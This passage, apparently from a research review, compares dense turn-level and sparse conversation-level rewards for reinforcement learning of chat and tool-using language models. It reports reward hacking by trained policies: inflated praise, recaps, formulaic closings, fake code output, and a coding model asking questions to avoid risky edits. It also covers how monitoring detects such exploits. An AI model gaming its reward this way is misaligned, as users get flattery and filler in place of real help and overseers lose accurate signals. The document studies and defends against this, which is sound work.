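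When Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the dense rewards alone, its success rate rose and then fell while the dense reward kept rising. This is direct evidence of a policy exploiting rewards inferred from outcomes. But the run used GRPO on the sum of the step rewards, so errors in how the reward was divided among an attempt's steps couldn't affect training. The policy must have exploited errors in the summed reward, on attempts unlike those in the reward model's training data.

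The length of the dense phase matters for the same reason. In a separate set of runs, success was 66.4 percent with three dense steps per cycle and 61.7 percent with five or ten, the same as GRPO. Adding random noise to the dense rewards lowered success to 60.9 percent at worst but didn't cause a collapse. That test didn't cover systematic errors, which are the kind a policy can exploit.

RSPO prevents the final policy from earning dense reward directly, but a predicted weakness is that habits could still reach the policy through the stored attempts. If the copy adds a recap to every conversation, the stored successes will contain recaps too. RSPO selects the most successful attempts, so there may be few failures with recaps to offset them. RSPO is also vulnerable to any exploit of the conversation score itself, and it needs a real score for every stored conversation.

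### Potential-based shaping

Shaping keeps the existing reward and adds the change in a potential to it. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) tried a version of this for spoken dialogue in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*. They trained networks on the returns of simulated dialogues, used them to spread the overall evaluation over the turns, and gave the policy this signal alongside the main reward. The policy learned faster with both simulated and real users.

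A policy trained on whole dialogues can't exploit even large errors in a learned potential, provided that the potential is zero at the end of the dialogue. The later changes in potential then cancel, leaving only a baseline that the current reply can't affect. A bad potential still adds noise, which a good one would reduce. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training, citing a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko.

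Turn-by-turn training credits each reply with only one change in the potential, so later changes don't offset that credit. Suppose the potential is a forecast of the customer's rating, and asking "Is everything sorted now?" raises it by 0.25. In whole-dialogue training, later changes in the forecast offset the 0.25, but in turn-by-turn training the question still gets full credit for it, so the policy learns to raise the forecast.

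Common training steps can also break the cancellation. If an algorithm divides the +0.25 by a standard deviation of 0.1 at one turn and the matching −0.25 by 0.5 at the next, a gain of 2.0 remains. Broadcast credit can instead remove the effect of shaping entirely. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that when GRPO scores a complete response, the potential differences add up to the final potential. That potential must be zero for the guarantee to hold.

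*PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, then uses one-step differences in potential as part of the advantage. This gives the right credit on average when the potential equals the true expected score, but any error in the potential directly affects the update. Different conversations rarely pass through the same state, so such groups would be hard to find.

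Most dense rewards from language models aren't differences in a potential function. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that bad outputs from such reward models can change which policy is best, and recommends using potentials unless the developer can justify something else. *HarnessMDP* (2026) finds that rewards for particular patterns of action can also change the best policy, so a bonus for clarifying questions has the same weakness.

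### Comparing each turn with a reference

A turn can score well merely because of progress made in an earlier turn. *TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) addresses this in tasks where a program scores every attempt, such as writing code that has to pass tests. The method, turn-level credit policy optimization (TCPO), compares each score with the best previous score. It gives an attempt credit for beating that score, a fixed bonus for preserving an earlier success, and a penalty for undoing one.

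An attempt that comes before any success and doesn't improve on the best score so far gets *hindsight credit* instead. This is the best score reached later, minus the average for comparable attempts in other runs. In the invented example below, that average is 0.7, the bonus for preserving a success is 0.1 and every other weight is 1.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Change since last attempt | TCPO credit |
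|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 20% | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 100% | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 70% | −0.3 | −0.3 |

If progress in a support chat could be scored this way, a goodbye after the solution would get only the fixed bonus, like attempt 4. A clarifying question would share credit for the later success, like attempt 2.

TCPO's last component could undo this for questions. For the non-improving attempts that were least probable under the policy, TCPO samples eight alternatives from the same history. If the alternatives' scores differ, TCPO replaces the original attempt's hindsight credit with its score minus their average. Suppose an assistant asks for an address, while the eight alternatives guess instead, and two happen to solve the problem at once. The question gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, even if asking always leads to success one turn later. Liao and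 colleagues chose one-step comparisons to isolate the current output, but such comparisons suit repeated attempts better than conversation.

Each component was tested on an 8-billion-parameter model. The figures are the share of problems for which at least one of eight runs produced a correct attempt.

| Source of credit | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-run reward | 56.6% | 27.9% |
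| Score of each attempt | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change since last attempt | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Comparison with best so far | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| Adding hindsight | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| Adding sampled alternatives | 65.2% | 32.2% |

Comparing scores with the best earlier score brought the largest gain over simple differences. The later steps brought smaller gains, with the last solving nine more maths problems out of 500. It added only 3 to 5 percent to training time.

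None of these tasks involves a user, and a program checks the result. If a learned turn reward model replaced that program, comparing replies at the same history would not remove errors triggered by the reply itself, because a warm message would still score higher than plainer alternatives. The bonus for preserving success could also reward filler once a problem is solved. TCPO trains with a fixed number of attempts, so its policy can't earn more of these bonuses by continuing, but a chat assistant often can.

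### Searching for exploits during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes Dynalize, which looks for exploits while the policy trains. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their rewards and looks for flaws in the high-scoring ones. It can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the list, and each match costs 0.5 points:

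$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

The main test, in mental-health counselling, used a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences between replies, so its rewards were not inferred from conversation scores. On MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, the policy trained on this reward alone peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 late in training. The policy trained with penalties reached 3.84 over the same period, although its reward was lower. Two other judges gave similar results. Without penalties, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent.

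In the multi-turn experiment with a simulated patient, every reply in a conversation got the same credit. The researchers thought the reward model might penalise repetition once it received the policy's earlier replies, but the policy still exploited the reward model's errors. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as in single-turn training.

In the multi-turn run that used penalties, the search produced 13. Besides stacked and either-or questions, the penalties covered recaps of what the patient had just said, inflated praise, and formulaic closings such as "Anything else you'd like to go over before we wrap?" These habits resemble those expected from a faulty split of conversation-level labels across turns, but they came from a preference model's errors. The list doesn't show how common each habit became, because a few examples are enough to produce a penalty.

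Dynalize works against over-rewarded habits that a reader can recognise in a single reply, but it is less suited to under-rewarded ones. If a policy has stopped asking for order numbers, the search has no questions to find, and their absence may look like ordinary directness. A flat penalty can also overcorrect. If the reward for a closing is 0.3 too high, subtracting 0.5 makes it 0.2 too low, even where a goodbye is appropriate.

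For inferred turn rewards, the search could start with conversations that have high turn rewards but low new conversation-level scores. The counselling data had no such score for individual replies, and this version of the search has not been tested.

### Relabelling and counterfactual examples

A frozen turn reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's messages become less like those in the logs it was trained on. A developer can collect new conversations from the current policy, score them, divide each score among the turns and refit the model. This corrects errors on message types that the logs lacked. Iterative Reward Calibration and the reward models in iStar and ITPO also update on the policy's own conversations.

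Relabelling still gives goodbyes too much reward if the policy keeps saying them mostly after successes. A developer can weaken this correlation between goodbyes and success by adding edited conversations. The table shows the effect on average scores in the earlier example, where solved chats scored 8 and unsolved chats scored 4. Warm goodbyes ended 40 of the 50 solved chats and 10 of the 50 unsolved ones.

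| Data | With warm goodbye | Without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 chats | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Plus 30 failures with warm goodbyes | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Plus 30 successes without them | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Adding failed conversations with polite endings removes only half of the excess in this example, so the developer also needs successful ones that end plainly. People should rate the edited versions, because copying the old score assumes that the goodbye has no effect and would also remove any credit it deserves. Editing works less well for clarifying questions, because removing one changes what the user says next. The developer can instead let the policy continue from the same point with and without the question.

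The Dynalize researchers tried something similar with their preference model. They paired about 15,000 replies that triggered penalties with better replies to the same prompts, and added these pairs to the original 30,000. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, and a new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different habits. These included one-word sign-offs such as "Night.", which the search labeled dismissive.

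That result suggests one round of correction may not be enough, but it doesn't show what repeated relabelling would do, because the researchers retrained the reward model only once, before the new run. They also chose preferred replies partly by the old model's scores, which may have preserved some of its other errors.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A stronger KL penalty slows the growth of every behavior, good or bad. Suppose an assistant uses a helpful check in 5 percent of replies and a useless recap in another 5 percent. The reward model correctly gives the check a reward of 0.4 and wrongly gives the recap 0.2. If we treat each as a separate choice, the formula given earlier predicts these shares after training.

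| KL weight $\beta$ | Helpful check | Useless recap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 28% |

Doubling the penalty reduces the recaps, but the assistant also skips the check in a quarter of its replies. If the reward model gave a higher reward for the recap than for the check, the recap would spread to more replies at either penalty setting. Reward hacking also occurred in the counselling run without Dynalize, even though its training loss included a KL term.

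Early stopping helps when exploitation appears late. In the counselling run trained on reward alone, choosing the best checkpoint would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45 points by which the run trailed Dynalize at the end. In creative writing, it would have recovered 2.9 of 4.8 points on a 100-point scale. These estimates are optimistic because the same benchmark was used to pick the best checkpoint and to measure the gain. Early stopping also keeps any bad habits the policy may have learned before the peak.

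### What to monitor during training

Early stopping requires a measurement that the policy isn't trained on. At regular intervals, the current policy should hold complete conversations that start from the same set of requests, including hard and ambiguous ones. People should score at least a sample of these conversations. A different language-model judge can score the rest, though it may share some of the training judge's errors. If the developer updates the turn reward model, one saved version should score all checkpoints so that their rewards are comparable.

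Developers need to track how often specific habits occur, as well as average scores. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, found that its Composer model had learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward didn't penalise code that the model hadn't written. The company noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward. Composer's exploit increased the number of questions, whereas a faulty split of a conversation-level label into turn rewards is more likely to reduce it, so developers need to watch for changes in both directions.

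| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | More turns without more success, or fewer turns mainly on hard requests |
| Closings | More goodbyes in unsolved conversations |
| Recaps | More recaps before anything has been settled |
| Agreement | Agreement rises with users who are wrong as well as those who are right |
| Questions and lookups | Fewer on ambiguous requests, or more on clear ones |

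Episode length deserves attention even when each per-step bonus is small, because repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026).

The clearest reason to stop training is a rise in the inferred reward over two or more checks while fresh conversation scores fall by more than chance would explain. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing 200 conversations at each of two checks gives a standard error of 0.2, so a fall of 0.4 is a reasonable threshold. Detecting a fall of 0.2 with the same confidence would take about 800 conversations per check. These thresholds are illustrative, and repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm.

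A rising inferred reward with a flat conversation score is weaker evidence of exploitation, but the developer should still read the highest-reward conversations before continuing. The developer should also stop the run if false agreement or abandoned hard requests increase sharply, even if the average score is steady, because improvements on easy requests can hide these failures in the average. The developer can then return to the last checkpoint before the change, test the suspected habit by editing conversations, and correct the reward before training again.

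## Dense and sparse rewards in controlled comparisons

Monitoring can reveal an exploit during training, but finding out whether the conversation score alone would have worked better takes a second run, trained on the unsplit score with everything else equal. Several research groups have compared dense and sparse rewards for language models. Their results disagree, partly because the runs often differ in more than the number of rewards the policy receives.

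### What a fair test needs

Both runs should learn from the same labels. If a language-model judge also grades each turn in the dense run, that run has extra information, and a better result may come from the judge's grades. Equal labels are hard to arrange because a frozen turn reward model trained on 5,000 rated conversations can score any number of new messages, while sparse training needs a score for every new conversation. A developer can fit another model to the same 5,000 ratings to predict the score of a complete conversation, and use it in the sparse run. Alternatively, the developer can collect ratings during training and give both runs the same number of rated conversations.

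Each run also needs its own learning rate, because dense and sparse rewards can produce updates of very different sizes. In the airline study, the dense run scored 14 points lower than the sparse one, and the researchers attributed most of that gap to the dense run's lower learning rate.

One run of each kind isn't enough to compare training methods. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested the same four trained models twice on the same 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed by −0.042 to +0.159 from the first test to the second, while the differences between training methods were mostly around 0.05. They therefore compared methods only within one batch of test conversations, which cancelled most of this noise. Training runs still varied. Their largest comparison implies that the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of about 0.04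 across seeds, where a seed fixes the random choices in a run. With that much noise, a developer needs about 15 seeds for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03.

Training has to last long enough for exploitation to appear. In the study of planted judge biases, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting a bias, so a comparison that stops after 50 steps could favour a reward that fails later. The final test should score new, complete conversations, with at least some of the scores coming from people.

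### Two controls

Policies trained with dense rewards often outperform those trained with a sparse pass-or-fail reward. The dense reward both divides credit among turns and distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, so either difference could explain the improvement. A control run that gives every turn the same detailed score isolates the effect of dividing credit. If dividing credit does no better than this control, the improvement came from the more detailed score.

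The other control keeps the same point values but shuffles them among the turns. In the parcel chat, the language model gave 5 of the 8 points to the replacement. After shuffling, one turn still gets 5 points, but it might be the apology. Shuffling preserves the total and the concentration but removes the information about which turn deserved the credit. If a policy learns just as well from shuffled credit, that information didn't help it.

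The developer has to shuffle the turn rewards after the turn reward model has scored a conversation. If the developer shuffled the labels before fitting the model, the model would average over the random placements and learn to split the reward almost evenly across turns.

Shuffling turn rewards within each conversation could also help detect exploitation. If a turn reward model scores recaps too highly, the extra credit goes to the recaps in the ordinary run but is equally likely to go to any turn of the conversation in the shuffled run. If recaps become common much faster in the ordinary run, the way the model divides credit among turns is the likely cause. No published study seems to have used shuffling this way.

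### Broadcast credit against credit for progress

Zhou and colleagues ran both controls on the retail tasks of tau2-bench. In these tasks, the assistant helps a simulated customer with an order, and a program then checks the shop's database. For each seed, an untrained Qwen3-14B model produced one batch of conversations, and they trained every version on that batch with GRPO.

The pass-or-fail version received 1 for a correct final database and 0 otherwise. The graded versions received partial credit for the share of required changes the assistant made. One applied the resulting advantage to every turn. Another divided it among the turns that moved the database towards the goal, and a third assigned those shares to random turns. The scores below are the average share of required changes that the model got right on 19 new tasks.

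| Training | Score | Difference from graded broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | −0.041 |
| Pass or fail | 0.484 | −0.079 |
| Graded, broadcast to all turns | 0.563 | – |
| Graded, on turns with progress | 0.510 | −0.053 |
| Graded, on random turns | 0.513 | −0.052 |
| Three grades only, broadcast | 0.560 | −0.003 |

The random-turns row covers four seeds, and the other rows cover five. Zhou and colleagues call all the graded versions dense, but the broadcast version uses a single score given at the end. That version has the best result in the table, and it does not divide the score among the turns.

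Graded scores help because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. About 35 percent of groups had identical scores under pass-or-fail scoring and so provided no learning signal, compared with about 10 percent under graded scoring. Using just three grades (0, 0.5 and 1) kept almost all of the benefit. Customer ratings from 0 to 10 are already graded, so a developer who has them shouldn't need to split them into turn rewards to get this improvement.

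Some of these differences are less certain than they look in the table. The pass-or-fail version ended below the untrained model on four of five seeds, but the average drop is only about 2.2 standard errors. With five seeds, that is weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that this reward does active harm. The graded version's gain over the untrained model is about 1.4 standard errors. The gap between the two trained versions is better established, with a 95 percent interval from 0.009 to 0.149.

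The comparison between progress turns and random turns is even less precise. Its interval runs from −0.07 to +0.10, which does not rule out a worthwhile benefit from choosing the right turns.

### Credit that misses the lookups

Credit for real progress did no better than credit for random turns because, in 98 percent of the conversations, all the measured progress fell on a single turn, the final change to the database. Success took a chain of five to eight tool calls, since the assistant had to find the customer, the order and the new product before it could exchange anything. These lookups don't change the database, so the progress split gave them no credit, even though the final change in every successful conversation used values they had returned.

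Zhou and colleagues call this a failure of *coverage*. Credit on one turn reaches only one step of the chain wherever it lands, whereas broadcast credit reaches every step. They measure concentration by the effective number of turns that carry the credit. The usual formula for this, with $a_t$ as the credit for turn $t$, is

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_t |a_t|\right)^2}{\sum_t a_t^2}$$

$k$ is 1 when one turn has all the credit and 5 when five turns share it equally. For the invented parcel chat, $k$ is 5.0 for the even split, 4.1 for least squares, 2.2 for the language model and 2.0 for forecast differences. Splits of a conversation rating can evidently be less concentrated than database progress, so they may lose less from poor coverage. But a split that covers many turns can still leave out a particular one. The language model's split gave no credit to the question about the order number.

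To find out when targeted credit works better than broadcast credit, the researchers built an artificial task of 12 turns, a few of which had to be correct in sequence. They varied the share of these necessary turns that the checker could recognise. Targeted credit overtook broadcast credit only when that share reached about 81 percent. It scored 0.43 lower than broadcast credit when the checker recognised none of the necessary turns individually, and 0.36 higher when it recognised all of them. In the retail tasks, the share is roughly 15 percent.

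The crossover hasn't appeared with a real language model. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was given correct labels for its lookups, which should have favoured targeted credit, targeted credit still did no better than broadcast credit.

### Replications and limits

The main finding also held on another benchmark, BFCL V3, where a program checks the state of the system after every turn. The program detects only changes to that state, and only about two of the five or six tool calls in a chain make one. Over eight seeds, success was 3.6 points lower than with broadcast credit when credit was concentrated on the turns with detected changes, and 3.4 points lower when it was moved to random turns. The interval for the difference between these two placements was narrower here, within 3.1 points of zero.

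ToolACE, a tool-using model from the Llama family, had a deficit of 4.8 points over 32 seeds. Zhou and colleagues then varied the number of credited turns, using 20 of those seeds. The total credit was the same in every version except the one in the last row of the table.

| Turns with credit | Difference in success from sharing it among all turns |
|---|---|
| One | −4.8 points |
| About three, where the checker detects a change | −1.7 |
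| About three, at random | −0.3 |
| Every tool call, about five or six | +1.0 |
| All turns, each with the full advantage | +3.3 |

The first row is strong evidence against putting all the credit on one turn. The other rows weaken the case against more moderate splits. Ordinary broadcast credit beat the three-turn split by 5.0 points, but 3.3 of those points came from its larger total credit, since it gives each turn the full advantage. The remaining 1.7 points could be noise. Doubling the learning rate for the three-turn split also cut its deficit from 5.0 to 2.4 points. Much of the deficit may therefore come from updates that are too small rather than from splitting the credit.

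Another version credited each turn with the progress made from that turn onwards, as whole-dialogue optimisation does, so lookups received credit for the booking change they made possible. This version scored highest of the eight on BFCL, but with five seeds the difference between it and spreading the same total over all turns was not statistically significant. The result fits the earlier argument that a lookup or a question needs credit for what happens later.

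The study's main limit is that every comparison with a real model covers a single policy update. Zhou and colleagues chose this so that all versions could train on identical conversations, since each policy would otherwise start collecting its own. A single update can't show a habit spreading over hundreds of steps, so the study provides no evidence about exploitation. The study also assigned turn credit using a database check, which misses lookups but doesn't over-reward warm goodbyes. The researchers treat methods that learn a new turn-level signal, such as SWEET-RL, as a different case, because such a signal might detect the lookups that the database check misses.

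### When few turns matter

Pernot and Retault (2026) seem to contradict this conclusion in *Drowning in Routine*. They argue that turn-level credit improves most on broadcast credit when only a few turns affect the outcome.

They call a turn *routine* if every reply the policy might give there leads to the same distribution of final scores, and *critical* otherwise. The *decision density* $\rho$ is the expected share of critical turns. Broadcast credit then produces an update with two parts:

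$$\hat{A}\sum_{\text{critical}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \hat{A}\sum_{\text{routine}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The routine part averages zero over many dialogues, but in any one dialogue it pushes the policy in some arbitrary direction. Its variance grows with the number of routine turns. A perfect critic gives every routine turn an advantage of exactly zero, so this noise never enters the update. If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine turns are added, the useful signal stays roughly constant under both methods, and only broadcast credit gets noisier. The ratio of signal to noise is then better with turn-level credit by a factor proportional to

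$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

If 4 turns in 100 matter, the factor is about 5, ignoring constants. The ratio improves only with the square root of the number of dialogues averaged, so broadcast credit would need about 25 times as many dialogues for an equally clear update. Pernot and Retault tested the formula in an artificial environment where they could set the density exactly, and it explained 99.9 percent of the variation over a fifty-fold range.

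These figures are upper limits because they assume a perfect critic. The advantage survives only while the variance of the critic's error stays below the decision density. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose advantages at critical turns have a variance of about 1 and the critic adds an independent error with variance $\varepsilon^2$ at every turn. The factor becomes roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \varepsilon^2}}$$

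With $\rho = 0.04$, an error variance of 0.04 reduces the factor from 5 to 3.5, and a variance of 0.25 reduces it to 1.9. Turn rewards need to be most accurate in long, mostly uneventful conversations, which would also benefit most from turn-level credit.

This calculation covers only random errors. Warm goodbyes after a solved problem are often routine turns, and if a turn reward model scores them too high, collecting more dialogues doesn't remove the error.

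The two papers are compatible if we distinguish the turns that matter from the turns that the reward identifies. Pernot and Retault assume that the critic identifies all the critical turns, including a lookup that becomes useful five turns later. The progress signal on tau2-bench identified only one. In a conversation of 100 turns with 6 critical ones, turn-level credit is better under both accounts if the rewards identify all 6. If the rewards identify only the last, broadcast credit is better under the coverage account, and the formula above no longer applies. If most turns matter, Pernot and Retault also expect broadcast credit to remain competitive, and it doesn't need a critic.

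Whether a turn is routine depends on the policy, so a lookup that the assistant always makes is routine even if the task requires it. The 14-billion-parameter model completed the necessary chain in only about 70 percent of its retail conversations, which suggests that its lookups still needed reinforcement.

An experiment could settle the matter by independently varying how many turns in a conversation matter and how many of those the turn rewards capture. It would need to run for many updates, because more data averages out unbiased noise but doesn't make up for turns the rewards miss.

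### Reward density in games and code

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) varied how often a policy received a reward in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 3,000 episodes with either PPO or RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. The game itself supplied the intermediate rewards. The untrained model succeeded in 29 percent of games.

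| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that dense rewards help but need tuning for each algorithm. The RLOO results support this conclusion. With PPO, the intermediate density left the model's performance unchanged, while the highest density produced the best result in the table. Density alone doesn't explain this pattern well. The two dense settings may have rewarded different intermediate steps, or the results may vary between runs. A developer who had tried only the intermediate setting with PPO would have concluded that dense rewards were useless.

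They also tested an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks. Rewarding only solutions that passed every test raised the success rate from 4 percent to 4.2 percent, while rewarding the share of tests passed raised it to 22 percent. The explanation is the same as for the improvement from grading on tau2-bench, since a model that almost never passes every test gets almost no signal from a pass-or-fail score. The result doesn't show that splitting a score among turns helps.

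Success also depended on the source of the tests, reaching only 7.2 or 9.3 percent when tests written by other language models replaced the official ones. An inferred turn reward is likewise a model's estimate, so results with a game's own rewards or official tests probably overstate how well inferred rewards will work for a developer.

### Turn rewards for search agents

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for rewarding individual turns. In its first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model called a search engine in the first of two turns and answered a trivia question in the second. Feedback from the search tool provided checkable intermediate rewards, such as one for running a search successfully.

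With GRPO, the model trained only on the final outcome stopped searching and answered no questions correctly. A version that added intermediate rewards to the final one and applied the total to every turn answered 33 percent correctly. Giving each turn its own reward, plus credit for the final outcome, raised this to 50 percent. These last two versions used the same kinds of reward and differed only in how they assigned credit to turns, so comparing them gives better evidence for turn-level credit than a comparison with the outcome-only version. The zero score mostly shows that the outcome-only run broke down, since the instruction-tuned model answered 16 percent correctly without further training.

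This success came in conditions that favour turn rewards. The rewards were checkable, and each conversation had only two turns, one of which was a search that clearly deserved credit. The method also compares several replies from every history, so the number of conversations it must generate grows exponentially with conversation length.

A larger experiment used PPO and up to four turns. A language-model judge graded each intermediate turn, so training with turn rewards used information that outcome-only training lacked. Averaged over seven sets of questions, accuracy was 44.7 percent with turn rewards and 43.2 percent with outcomes alone. Formatting may explain part of the 1.5-point gap, because wrongly formatted answers can't be marked correct. Nearly all answers from the model with turn rewards had the right format, compared with 90 percent from the outcome-only model. Outcome-only training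 was also less stable, and when a baseline collapsed, the researchers used its last good checkpoint.

Wei and colleagues only briefly mention the most worrying result for inferred turn rewards. They also split each conversation into turns and trained on each turn as an independent example, which is essentially turn-by-turn optimisation.

| Reward | Whole conversations | Separate turns |
|---|---|---|
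| Outcome only | 43.2% | 33.5% |
| Outcome and turn rewards | 44.7% | 29.3% |

Training on separate turns often produced high intermediate rewards and low outcome rewards. Wei and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of the turn rewards, and it closely resembles the predicted exploit. Much of the drop in accuracy came from splitting the conversations, which lowered it by almost 10 points even with outcome rewards. But adding turn rewards helped slightly when training on whole conversations and lowered accuracy by about 4 more points when training on separate turns. The turn rewards came from a judge, so this doesn't show that policies exploit errors in splitting a conversation score. It is still a reason for caution about the SOTOPIA-RL and GELI studies, which also trained each turn on its own reward.

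### Are sparse rewards harder to exploit?

A common argument for sparse rewards is that they give a policy fewer things to exploit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods, but do not test it. They write that every added reward component is another target for the policy, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they "offer fewer degrees of freedom".

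The argument is somewhat persuasive for inferred turn rewards, because splitting the score adds errors that weren't in the original label. But a policy can also exploit a single score. For example, the arithmetic model that learned to write fake "python" output received only one reward per answer.

Yang and colleagues themselves note that sparse rewards can leave a model reaching correct answers for the wrong reasons, because nothing checks the intermediate steps. For example, a support assistant might get a perfect rating for a lucky guess.

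The number of possible exploits doesn't determine how quickly a policy finds one. A noisy sparse reward slows all learning, including the learning of exploits, so after 200 steps a policy trained on it may have learned fewer exploits only because it has changed less. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints at which both policies have improved equally on fresh conversation scores, and then count the exploits each has learned.

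Direct evidence is scarce. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports an inconclusive coding experiment in which rewarding partial success made a negligible difference to how much the model exploited its tests.

### How the studies compare

Among the studies of conversation, iStar comes closest to a fair test, although GPT-4o was the only judge of its final dialogues. ITPO gives the best evidence that a learned split of a conversation's outcome contains useful information, because it also tests a random split. The controlled comparisons on tool use have more seeds or cleaner rewards, but their turn rewards don't come from conversation ratings.

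The table lists only clear cases.

| Requirement | Met by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| A run trained on outcomes alone | iStar, ITPO, airline study, Zhou and colleagues, Wei and colleagues | SOTOPIA-RL, GELI |
| Turn rewards inferred from conversation scores | iStar, ITPO, SOTOPIA-RL, GELI | Airline study, Zhou and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, Wang and Ammanabrolu |
| Learning rate suited to each run | Zhou and colleagues, in part | Airline study |
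| Several seeds | Zhou and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, iStar | GELI |
| Hundreds of updates | iStar | Zhou and colleagues |
| Complete new conversations, with some scores from people or other judges | SOTOPIA-RL | iStar, GELI |
| Broadcast credit from the same score | Zhou and colleagues, iStar, ITPO | GELI |
| Shuffled or random turn credit | Zhou and colleagues, ITPO | SOTOPIA-RL, Wei and colleagues |
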